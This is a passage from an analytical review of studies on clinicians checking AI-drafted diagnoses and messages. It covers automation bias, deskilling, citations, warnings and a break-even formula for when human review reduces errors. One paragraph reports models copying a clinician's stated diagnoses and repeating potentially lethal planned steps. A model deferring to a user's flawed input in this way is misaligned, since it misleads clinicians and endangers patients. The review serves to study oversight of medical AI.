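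Medical students show the same combination of benefit and risk. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the limits of AI and then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students with low initial scores gained the most.

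Hayden and colleagues also asked the students how much the chatbot had influenced them. Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence, which would be consistent with automation bias. The inference is weak, because a student can say the chatbot influenced them "a lot" without believing that the change was an improvement. The study also had no group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot, and some students would probably have changed a right answer to a wrong one on their own.

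### Drafts in a clinician's inbox

In the experiments so far, clinicians made their own diagnosis with advice from a machine. Under the draft rule, they often edit a finished text instead. American hospitals already use models this way to answer patients' messages in online portals.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 practising primary care physicians answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. On average, they missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

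If about 40% of the flawed drafts went out untouched and about two thirds went out with the error still in them, then in roughly a quarter of cases the physician changed something but left the error in place. Editing a draft therefore doesn't always mean verifying it, and a hospital that counted edits to judge its doctors' reviewing would overestimate how well they were doing it.

The study was small, and no group answered the messages without drafts, so it can't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made on their own. It still resembles the draft rule more closely than the Qazi trial does, because the physicians had to decide whether a particular draft was fit to send to a patient.

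Doctors behave differently in studies of real inboxes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live systems that reported usage, clinicians used between 12% and about 36% of the drafts. In one hospital study, by Afshar and colleagues, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the example replies from that study, they kept the polite phrases but rewrote much of the substance.

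These results suggest that many doctors do not simply approve what they are given. They don't show what share of wrong drafts doctors catch, though, because the researchers did not count those drafts or record what happened to them. Doctors may reject a draft for its tone or length and then accept a well-written one with a wrong dose. The 2.6% also covers all drafts, while Biro and colleagues' figures cover only drafts with errors.

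Hu and colleagues describe a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. When doctors edited GPT-4's drafts, their replies were more alike than when they wrote alone. Greater consistency can be an improvement, but it could also mean that the drafts shaped what each doctor considered saying. Most of the live systems used GPT-4. As models improve, doctors may use more of the drafts, which could make them more complacent.

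A trial in real clinics found no sign of doctors copying a model's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' clinical notes from consultations with and without chatbot assistance. A classification program was barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart. The trial also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

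This is good evidence against wholesale copying, and it comes from ordinary work with real patients, but it is weaker evidence about missed errors. If the chatbot was usually right, physicians who adopted its assessments and physicians who reasoned independently would mostly have written the same assessments. Automation bias is visible only when the model is wrong, and a comparison of all the notes together could easily miss a few such cases.

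Studies may differ partly because clinicians saw the AI's recommendation at different points in their reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. A reviewer who opens a finished draft always sees the recommendation first. The next section examines remedies, such as recording one's own diagnosis first and the behavioural nudges that the Qazi team tested in a later trial.

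### Losing the skill to check

To recognise a wrong diagnosis, a reviewer needs enough skill to suspect the right one. If clinicians stop practising that skill because a model does the work, they may get worse at checking the model. AHRQ calls this deskilling. It also mentions that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it. A doctor who did not write the notes may therefore remember less about the patient when checking the draft.

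The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software, which is not a language model, can mark possible growths on the screen in real time. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They looked only at colonoscopies the doctors did without the software, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

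Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before the software arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were otherwise alike, roughly one in five of those who would previously have had an adenoma found no longer did.

That condition is the weak point because the study was observational, and nobody assigned procedures at random to the period before or after. The mix of patients could have changed, or the doctors could have been busier. Doctors may also have chosen to use the software on patients they thought more likely to have growths, leaving the others for unassisted procedures. The researchers still found the decline after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

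A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

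| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they used the software. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than before they had used it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval excludes a fall of more than about five points, so a lasting decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely on this measure.

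The two studies can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to a prompt might search less carefully when it is missing, then recover once they know it won't come back. The Norwegian figures also exclude polyps smaller than 5 mm, so they would not show a loss of attention to very small adenomas, which accounted for much of the software's benefit in an earlier trial. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the result for that group is uncertain.

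Neither study shows that doctors who use language models become worse at diagnosis. Spotting a growth on a screen takes seconds and depends on visual attention, while working out the cause of chest pain depends on knowledge and reasoning, which may fade at a different rate. The Polish pattern would still be the more worrying for the draft rule because a reviewer, like the Polish doctors, has AI help every day, and needs unaided judgement only for the occasional draft that is wrong.

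Doctors in training raise a separate problem because they may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the software, but the trial did not establish that they learned anything lasting from it. Similarly, a resident who spends several years reviewing a model's drafts might perform well with the model but never learn to build a differential alone. Sánchez proposes that hospitals periodically test clinicians' unaided performance. This would at least detect the problem, though the proposal still needs to be evaluated.

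## How to organise a check that finds errors

A hospital can decide when reviewers see the model's draft, what evidence appears beside it and how much of the work they do themselves. These choices won't stop every mistake from misleading reviewers, but each affects how many of the model's errors they correct and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. Average scores can hide these effects, because physicians who follow a good model more often will score higher without getting any better at noticing when it is wrong.

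### Who goes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians a model's opinion before and after they formed their own. The 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group pasted in each case and saw the model's diagnoses and proposed next steps before answering. The other group first answered with the help of ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case and their answer, read the model's analysis, and kept or revised their answer. The system could also produce a table comparing the physician's and the model's opinions and criticising each diagnosis.

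| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary references | 75% |
| Model second | 82% |
| Model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The table uses the mean of 87% for the model alone because the other scores are also means. The trial's abstract gives 90%, and the median was 89.5%. The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that saw the model second, so some of that group's improvement may be due to looking at the case again.

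The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

This result is weak evidence that showing the draft first helps physicians catch the model's mistakes. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and the model scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians, so physicians would tend to do better the more they deferred to it.

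Asking for the physician's answer first also shows when reading the model's analysis makes that answer worse. In the group that saw the model second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) after the physician read the model's analysis and fell in 12 (8%), 11 of them by one point out of four. This comparison is impossible for the other group because nobody knows what those physicians would have written without the model.

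Letting the physician go first can also make the model's opinion less independent. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the model had seen the physician's answer, the list it was meant to produce independently contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. The difference is very large, although the sample covered only two of the six written cases.

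Lopez and colleagues found the same problem in newer models, and it also affected what the models recommended. They gave models the plans of an imaginary inexperienced clinician, including some steps that medical raters judged could kill the patient. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of those steps. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered much of the diagnostic accuracy lost to bad input. A simpler solution is for the software to send the model the case without the clinician's opinion, and to compare the two opinions only after both are finished.

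Physicians who commit to a diagnosis first can still benefit from the model. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then read a model's suggestions. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, though they sometimes gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

### What citations do to a reviewer

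A draft can include the guideline or textbook passages it is based on, so that the reviewer can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built such a system for skin disease, called CORA (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). It searches a library of medical texts, checks whether it has found enough, searches up to twice more if it has not, and then answers with citations.

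In a study of CORA, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

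To find out whether the physicians relied on CORA appropriately, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician adopts the system's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong at first and the system was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician keeps the original answer, out of those where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong.

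A physician who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians in the study scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were clearly doing more than deferring. Chanda and colleagues report enough counts to work out what happened to all 736 decisions.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer was right |
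|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

The two reliance measures make the check look better than it was because they use only the middle rows. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. The physicians missed most of the other errors because they did not know the answer either. CORA was right in 644 decisions, and the physician ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of them, either by changing to it or by keeping it, a wrongful override rate of about 10%.

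The citations had a strong association with what physicians did when they disagreed with CORA.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they switched to that answer 77% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. So believing that a source backed the advice did little to help them tell good advice from bad.

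The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The 95% intervals are 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. To show that the citations caused the deference, researchers would have to assign good, irrelevant and missing citations at random. The study also had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may have come from a second attempt.

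Trusting a supported answer was reasonable on average. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. These percentages imply that about 13 of CORA's 24 errors were in the fifth of questions without support. A hospital could therefore examine an answer more closely when it lacks support. Apparent support is a much weaker reason to skip further checks, since the other 11 errors were in answers that seemed supported.

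### Whether a quotation supports the claim

Many citations point to a whole article or a long section of a guideline, which a busy clinician may not have time to read. Short, exact quotations are easier to check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models could provide them. With a model's help, they wrote 222 questions answerable from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They gave each model the relevant sections and told it to attach a word-for-word quotation to every medical claim.

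A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the source. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. On a sample, its judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The last column of the table also counts claims for which a search of the same sections found the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support somewhere in the sections |
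|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The strongest models almost never invented quotations, and quotations that contradicted a claim were extremely rare. The usual problem was a claim with a detail missing from its quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but did not mention the twelfth week.

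Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had read, so better software could probably find much of it. Zhang and colleagues found that most models did better when the instructions explicitly required a quotation to support every point. Until the software improves, a quotation that only partly supports a point may be risky in the way the CORA study suggests, because it concerns the right disease and drug and gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking.

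Even perfect quotations from guidelines would not show that a diagnosis is right, since a guideline can support the treatment of a disease the patient doesn't have. Quotations from the patient's notes would be more relevant, but the model would select them and could leave out a clue it had missed.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations might help a reviewer find a flaw in the model's reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

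| Format | Gain over no model, percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The study's figures therefore give only limited support to its conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

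Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the top diagnosis was right in 65%. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's output was equally right or equally wrong in every format. They note that this restriction also excludes the cases where the model's help made the most difference.

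The result for the lists is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking about what might be missing. The comparison is rough, because the model was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones. But the risk matters for the draft rule, since many systems give a differential diagnosis. If the list for the patient with the torn aorta contained five plausible conditions but not dissection, the doctor could assume it was complete.

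Other experiments also give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from models, describes two of them. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

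A warning about a particular draft may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial with planted errors, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

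Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and a red, yellow or green rating for each case. Three models from other families produced the ratings, and the software averaged them. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is some of the best evidence that a design can reduce the harm from wrong advice, because it assigned the warnings at random and included known errors. It can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians caught more errors, made better use of the sound recommendations, or both.

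The traffic light may also work less well on a model's natural errors than on errors that a researcher has inserted into a good answer. Other models can probably recognise many inserted errors, but natural errors are often harder for them to detect because, as an earlier section described, some cases are difficult for models from every developer. If all three rating models also diagnosed an embolism in the patient with the torn aorta, the doctor would see a green light beside the wrong diagnosis.

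### Dividing the work between model and physician

Guardrailed AMIE, the Google system described in the first section, divides the work by task. The model interviews the patient and drafts a note and a message, and a physician decides whether to approve them.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the model under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

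| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important warning symptoms covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison with the clinicians is less reliable. Stutz and Harris (2025) caution in Google's own summary of the work, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, that the clinicians had not been trained for this unusual way of working, so the test probably underestimates what they can do.

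The last row matters most for the draft rule. When physicians reviewed AMIE's notes, their edits improved the diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Overall, independent raters found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing. In 43.3% of scenarios, they judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately.

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. Edits to a good draft are less likely to improve it and more likely to make it worse. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes, sometimes by deleting the justification for the diagnosis, and the raters may have had a different purpose in mind for the notes than the reviewers did. The reviewers also had no special training. In interviews, they called the work demanding and said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

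The reviewers did one kind of check well. AMIE's notes sometimes contained invented or misremembered details, about as often as the clinicians' notes did, and the reviewers consistently corrected them. In one case, AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer can find that kind of mistake by comparing the note with the transcript, but the comparison won't reveal a symptom that AMIE never asked about.

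A physician can also supervise the conversation as it happens. In a study with real patients, Google Research had a physician watch every AMIE chat over a live video call, ready to step in if certain safety criteria were met. Another clinician received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient in person. Vedadi and colleagues describe a French system called Mo in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Live supervision can stop dangerous advice quickly, but it takes so much physician time that it would be hard to provide on a large scale.

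It may be more useful for the second clinician to see the patient than for the first to watch the chat. The second clinician can ask new questions and examine the patient, and so gather evidence that the model did not select. The trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* divided the work similarly. The chatbot interviewed patients before a specialist saw them, and physicians showed no sign of copying its assessments.

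### Checks that do not depend on the draft

A check is independent of a draft if the reviewer would look at the same evidence and form the same opinion whatever the draft said. Citations, quotations and explanations do not meet this standard, because the model chooses or writes them along with its answer. Ratings from other models meet it only in part. The draft need not influence them, but they depend on the same notes, and the models may share the same weaknesses. AMIE's reviewers can read the patient's own words, but they do so alongside a finished diagnosis.

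The independent diagnosis described in the first section comes closest to a check that finds errors, provided that the clinician records it before opening the draft and the model receives the findings without the clinician's opinion. Everett's second group answered first, but the model then saw their answers, so its agreement with them was weak evidence that they were right.

A hospital also needs a rule for disagreements, because clinicians who make a correct diagnosis first may still abandon it after seeing the model's. Every physician in the CORA study answered alone before seeing CORA's answer, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that differed from it. The rule could require new evidence, such as another examination, a test or the opinion of a colleague who has seen neither diagnosis, rather than letting the clinician settle the disagreement by rereading the draft.

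The CORA figures give a rough idea of what such a rule could achieve. It would have flagged all 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician was right, and the 171 in which the reverse was true. In total, it would have flagged at least 30% of all decisions, which would mean a lot of extra work. It would have missed any of the remaining 44 errors in which the physician and CORA had chosen the same wrong answer.

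This kind of check also takes time. In Everett's trial, the group that answered first spent about a minute longer on each case than the group that saw the model first, though the difference was not significant. But both groups had to write out a full answer, so a hospital that now asks clinicians only to read and approve a draft would lose much more time, including a good part of the 40% of time that AMIE saved. Late advice may also be less useful, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions had little effect once physicians had formed a hypothesis. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a suspected embolism than for a sore throat.

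In the chest-pain case, a doctor who had written down "possible dissection" before seeing the draft would have to withhold the anticoagulant until a scan had shown the aorta. If the doctor, like the draft, had suspected an embolism, there would be no disagreement to resolve, and only a fixed requirement, such as the dissection score from the first section, would prompt someone to look for the tear.

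## Whether a human check lowers the number of errors

Reviewers can correct many of a model's mistakes and still leave patients with more wrong diagnoses than the model alone would, because they also replace right answers with wrong ones. The fourth premise of the case for the draft rule is that checking prevents more harm than it causes. This may be true of a reviewer checking one model but no longer true when the same reviewer checks a better one.

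### The break-even point

Suppose a model gets a share *e* of its diagnoses wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and replaces a share *f* of the right ones with wrong ones (the wrongful override rate). Per case, the review removes e × d errors on average and adds (1 − e) × f, so it lowers the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer with a catch rate of 65% and a wrongful override rate of 2%.

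| | Model wrong in 10% of cases | Model wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 65 | 13 |
| Right answers the reviewer makes wrong | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 53 | about 27 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but almost halves the weaker model's errors and adds to the stronger model's. The reviewer corrects as many errors as they introduce when the model's error rate, e, equals f ÷ (d + f), which is 3% for this reviewer.

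A catch rate of 65% may be optimistic. The primary care physicians described earlier, who answered messages using AI-written drafts, caught only about a third of the errors. The next table gives the highest wrongful override rate at which review does not increase the number of errors.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Reviewer corrects 65% of errors | Reviewer corrects a third of errors |
|---|---|---|
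| 17% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, weights all errors equally and assumes that nobody corrects them later. It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. It compares review only with letting the model's answer stand, so a clinic can't use it to decide whether to adopt a model.

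A hospital can apply the formula to each group of patients separately. If a model is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 10% of chest-pain cases, the reviewer in the example should check only the chest-pain cases.

### Rare errors that kill

To allow for severity, let *H* be the average harm from the model errors that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the average harm from the errors that the reviewer introduces. Let *c* be the average cost per case of the reviewer's time and the patient's wait, in the same units. Review does more good than harm if

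e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × h + c

Suppose that two of the 20 errors the model makes in 1,000 cases are catastrophic, and that a catastrophic error counts as 100 units of harm and an ordinary one as 1. Without review, the total harm is 218 units (2 × 100 + 18). If the reviewer catches 65% of both kinds and introduces about 20 ordinary errors, the total falls to about 96. Review then raises the number of errors from 20 to 27 but cuts the harm by more than half. It is justified as long as its time and delay count for less than 0.12 units per patient, or about one ordinary error for every eight patients.

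This result assumes that none of the reviewer's own errors is catastrophic. If one in ten were, total harm would rise to about 290 units, and the hospital would do better without the review. High stakes therefore justify a check only when the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds.

In the chest-pain case, some overrides are much more dangerous than others. If a reviewer doubts a correct draft of "pulmonary embolism" and orders a scan of the aorta first, the patient waits for the anticoagulant until the scan is done. But a reviewer who changes a correct "aortic dissection" to "pulmonary embolism" because embolism is far more common may kill the patient. A hospital could let reviewers add precautions freely but require a second opinion before they remove one.

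### Two studies that allow an estimate

Few studies report enough to work out both *d* and *f*. Two that do are the study of CORA, the skin-disease system from the previous section, and a Spanish study by Cusacovich and colleagues of a diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations.

The assistant helped by the usual measure. After adjustment, the doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% without them. The improvement in their first choice was smaller and not statistically significant. The doctors without suggestions also had no reference materials, which they would have in a real clinic.

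Those results compare doctors with and without the assistant. The published counts also allow a rough comparison between the assistant's own answers and the doctors' first diagnoses in the 140 consultations where its suggestions were visible.

| | CORA | Consultation assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 736 | 140 |
| System wrong | 92 | 51 |
| Physician right although the system was wrong | 31 (34%) | about 6 (12%) |
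| Physician wrong although the system was right | 67 of 644 (10%) | about 16 of 89 (18%) |
| Errors in the physicians' final answers | 128 | 61 |

In both studies, the physicians' final answers contained more errors than the system's. To match the system's accuracy, the physicians would have needed wrongful override rates of about 5% with CORA and 7% with the assistant.

Neither study tested the draft rule directly. The physicians using CORA answered multiple-choice questions and had no patient to examine. The consultation assistant could mark more than one diagnosis as highly likely, which makes its count of right answers look better than if it had to choose one. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the assistant alone.

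The benefit did vary with the difficulty of the case. Visible suggestions raised top-three accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. The study defined a hard case as one on which unassisted doctors did badly, so chance exaggerates this pattern. A case could count as hard because a few doctors were unlucky with it, and the next doctors would probably have done better even without help. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* reports a similar pattern for rare diseases. Physicians' unaided accuracy varied widely with how common the disease was, but with a model's help it stayed between 47% and 50%.

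### Physicians with a model against the model alone

Most trials compare physicians who have a model with physicians who don't, which can show that the model helps physicians. To show that physicians improve on the model's own diagnoses, a trial must also score the model alone on the same cases.

The best-known trial comparing physicians with and without a language model tested GPT-4 in late 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

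The comparison favours the model, though people often cite this gap as proof that physicians make a model's diagnoses worse. The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own, and a fifth of those given GPT-4 had never used it before. The model's score comes from only three runs of the six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the physicians working without it ran from 2 to 30 points. Asking a chatbot questions is also a different task from reviewing its finished diagnosis.

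At best, training physicians to use a language model narrows the gap between their scores and the model's own. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a later trial in Pakistan by the team that ran the trials with planted errors. All 58 physicians who completed it had taken a course on using language models. Those who could consult a model averaged 71.4%, while those who had only conventional references averaged 42.6%. The model was GPT-4o, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where the researchers work. On its own, it scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (95% interval 5.5 to 17.5). The trial didn't measure how much of the gain came from the training, because both groups took the course. The unassisted physicians also scored far lower than those in Boston and California had, which left more room to improve.

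The results were similar for treatment decisions. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial with 92 physicians. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outscore GPT-4 alone. The model alone again had the highest average in the trial from the previous section that varied whether the physician or the model went first.

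### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by converting each result to a common scale. One such scale, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Researchers conventionally call a value of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 420 papers on people working with generative AI in all fields and compares the results with the same team's 2024 analysis of mostly older systems. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Feuerriegel and colleagues, is a narrower analysis covering 15 studies and 498 physicians.

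| People with AI, in… | Compared with people alone | Compared with whichever was better, people or AI |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, mostly older AI (2024) | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| All fields, generative AI (2026) | +0.53 | −0.35 |
| Diagnosis with language models | +0.20 | not reported |

The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The experiments also differed so much that the average does not reliably predict the result for any one task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this pattern may have other causes.

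There is less evidence specific to medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined result was compatible with almost any effect. Clinicians with a model scored about five points higher on combined tests of diagnosis and management, but that estimate also comes from only two studies. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies of medical AI.

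UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than those of either alone. Adding even medical students' diagnoses to those of one or more models improved the result. Pooling separate opinions preserves knowledge that can be lost when a clinician defers to the model. The study therefore supports the previous section's case for independent diagnoses more strongly than it supports asking clinicians to read and approve a finished draft.

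### When the model checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a language model checks the clinician's work, which reverses the roles in the draft rule. A clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, sees the patient and fills in the record. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads each part of the record as the officer finishes it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open a red alert before continuing but still makes every decision.

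*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians saw only the records, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down. Most of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

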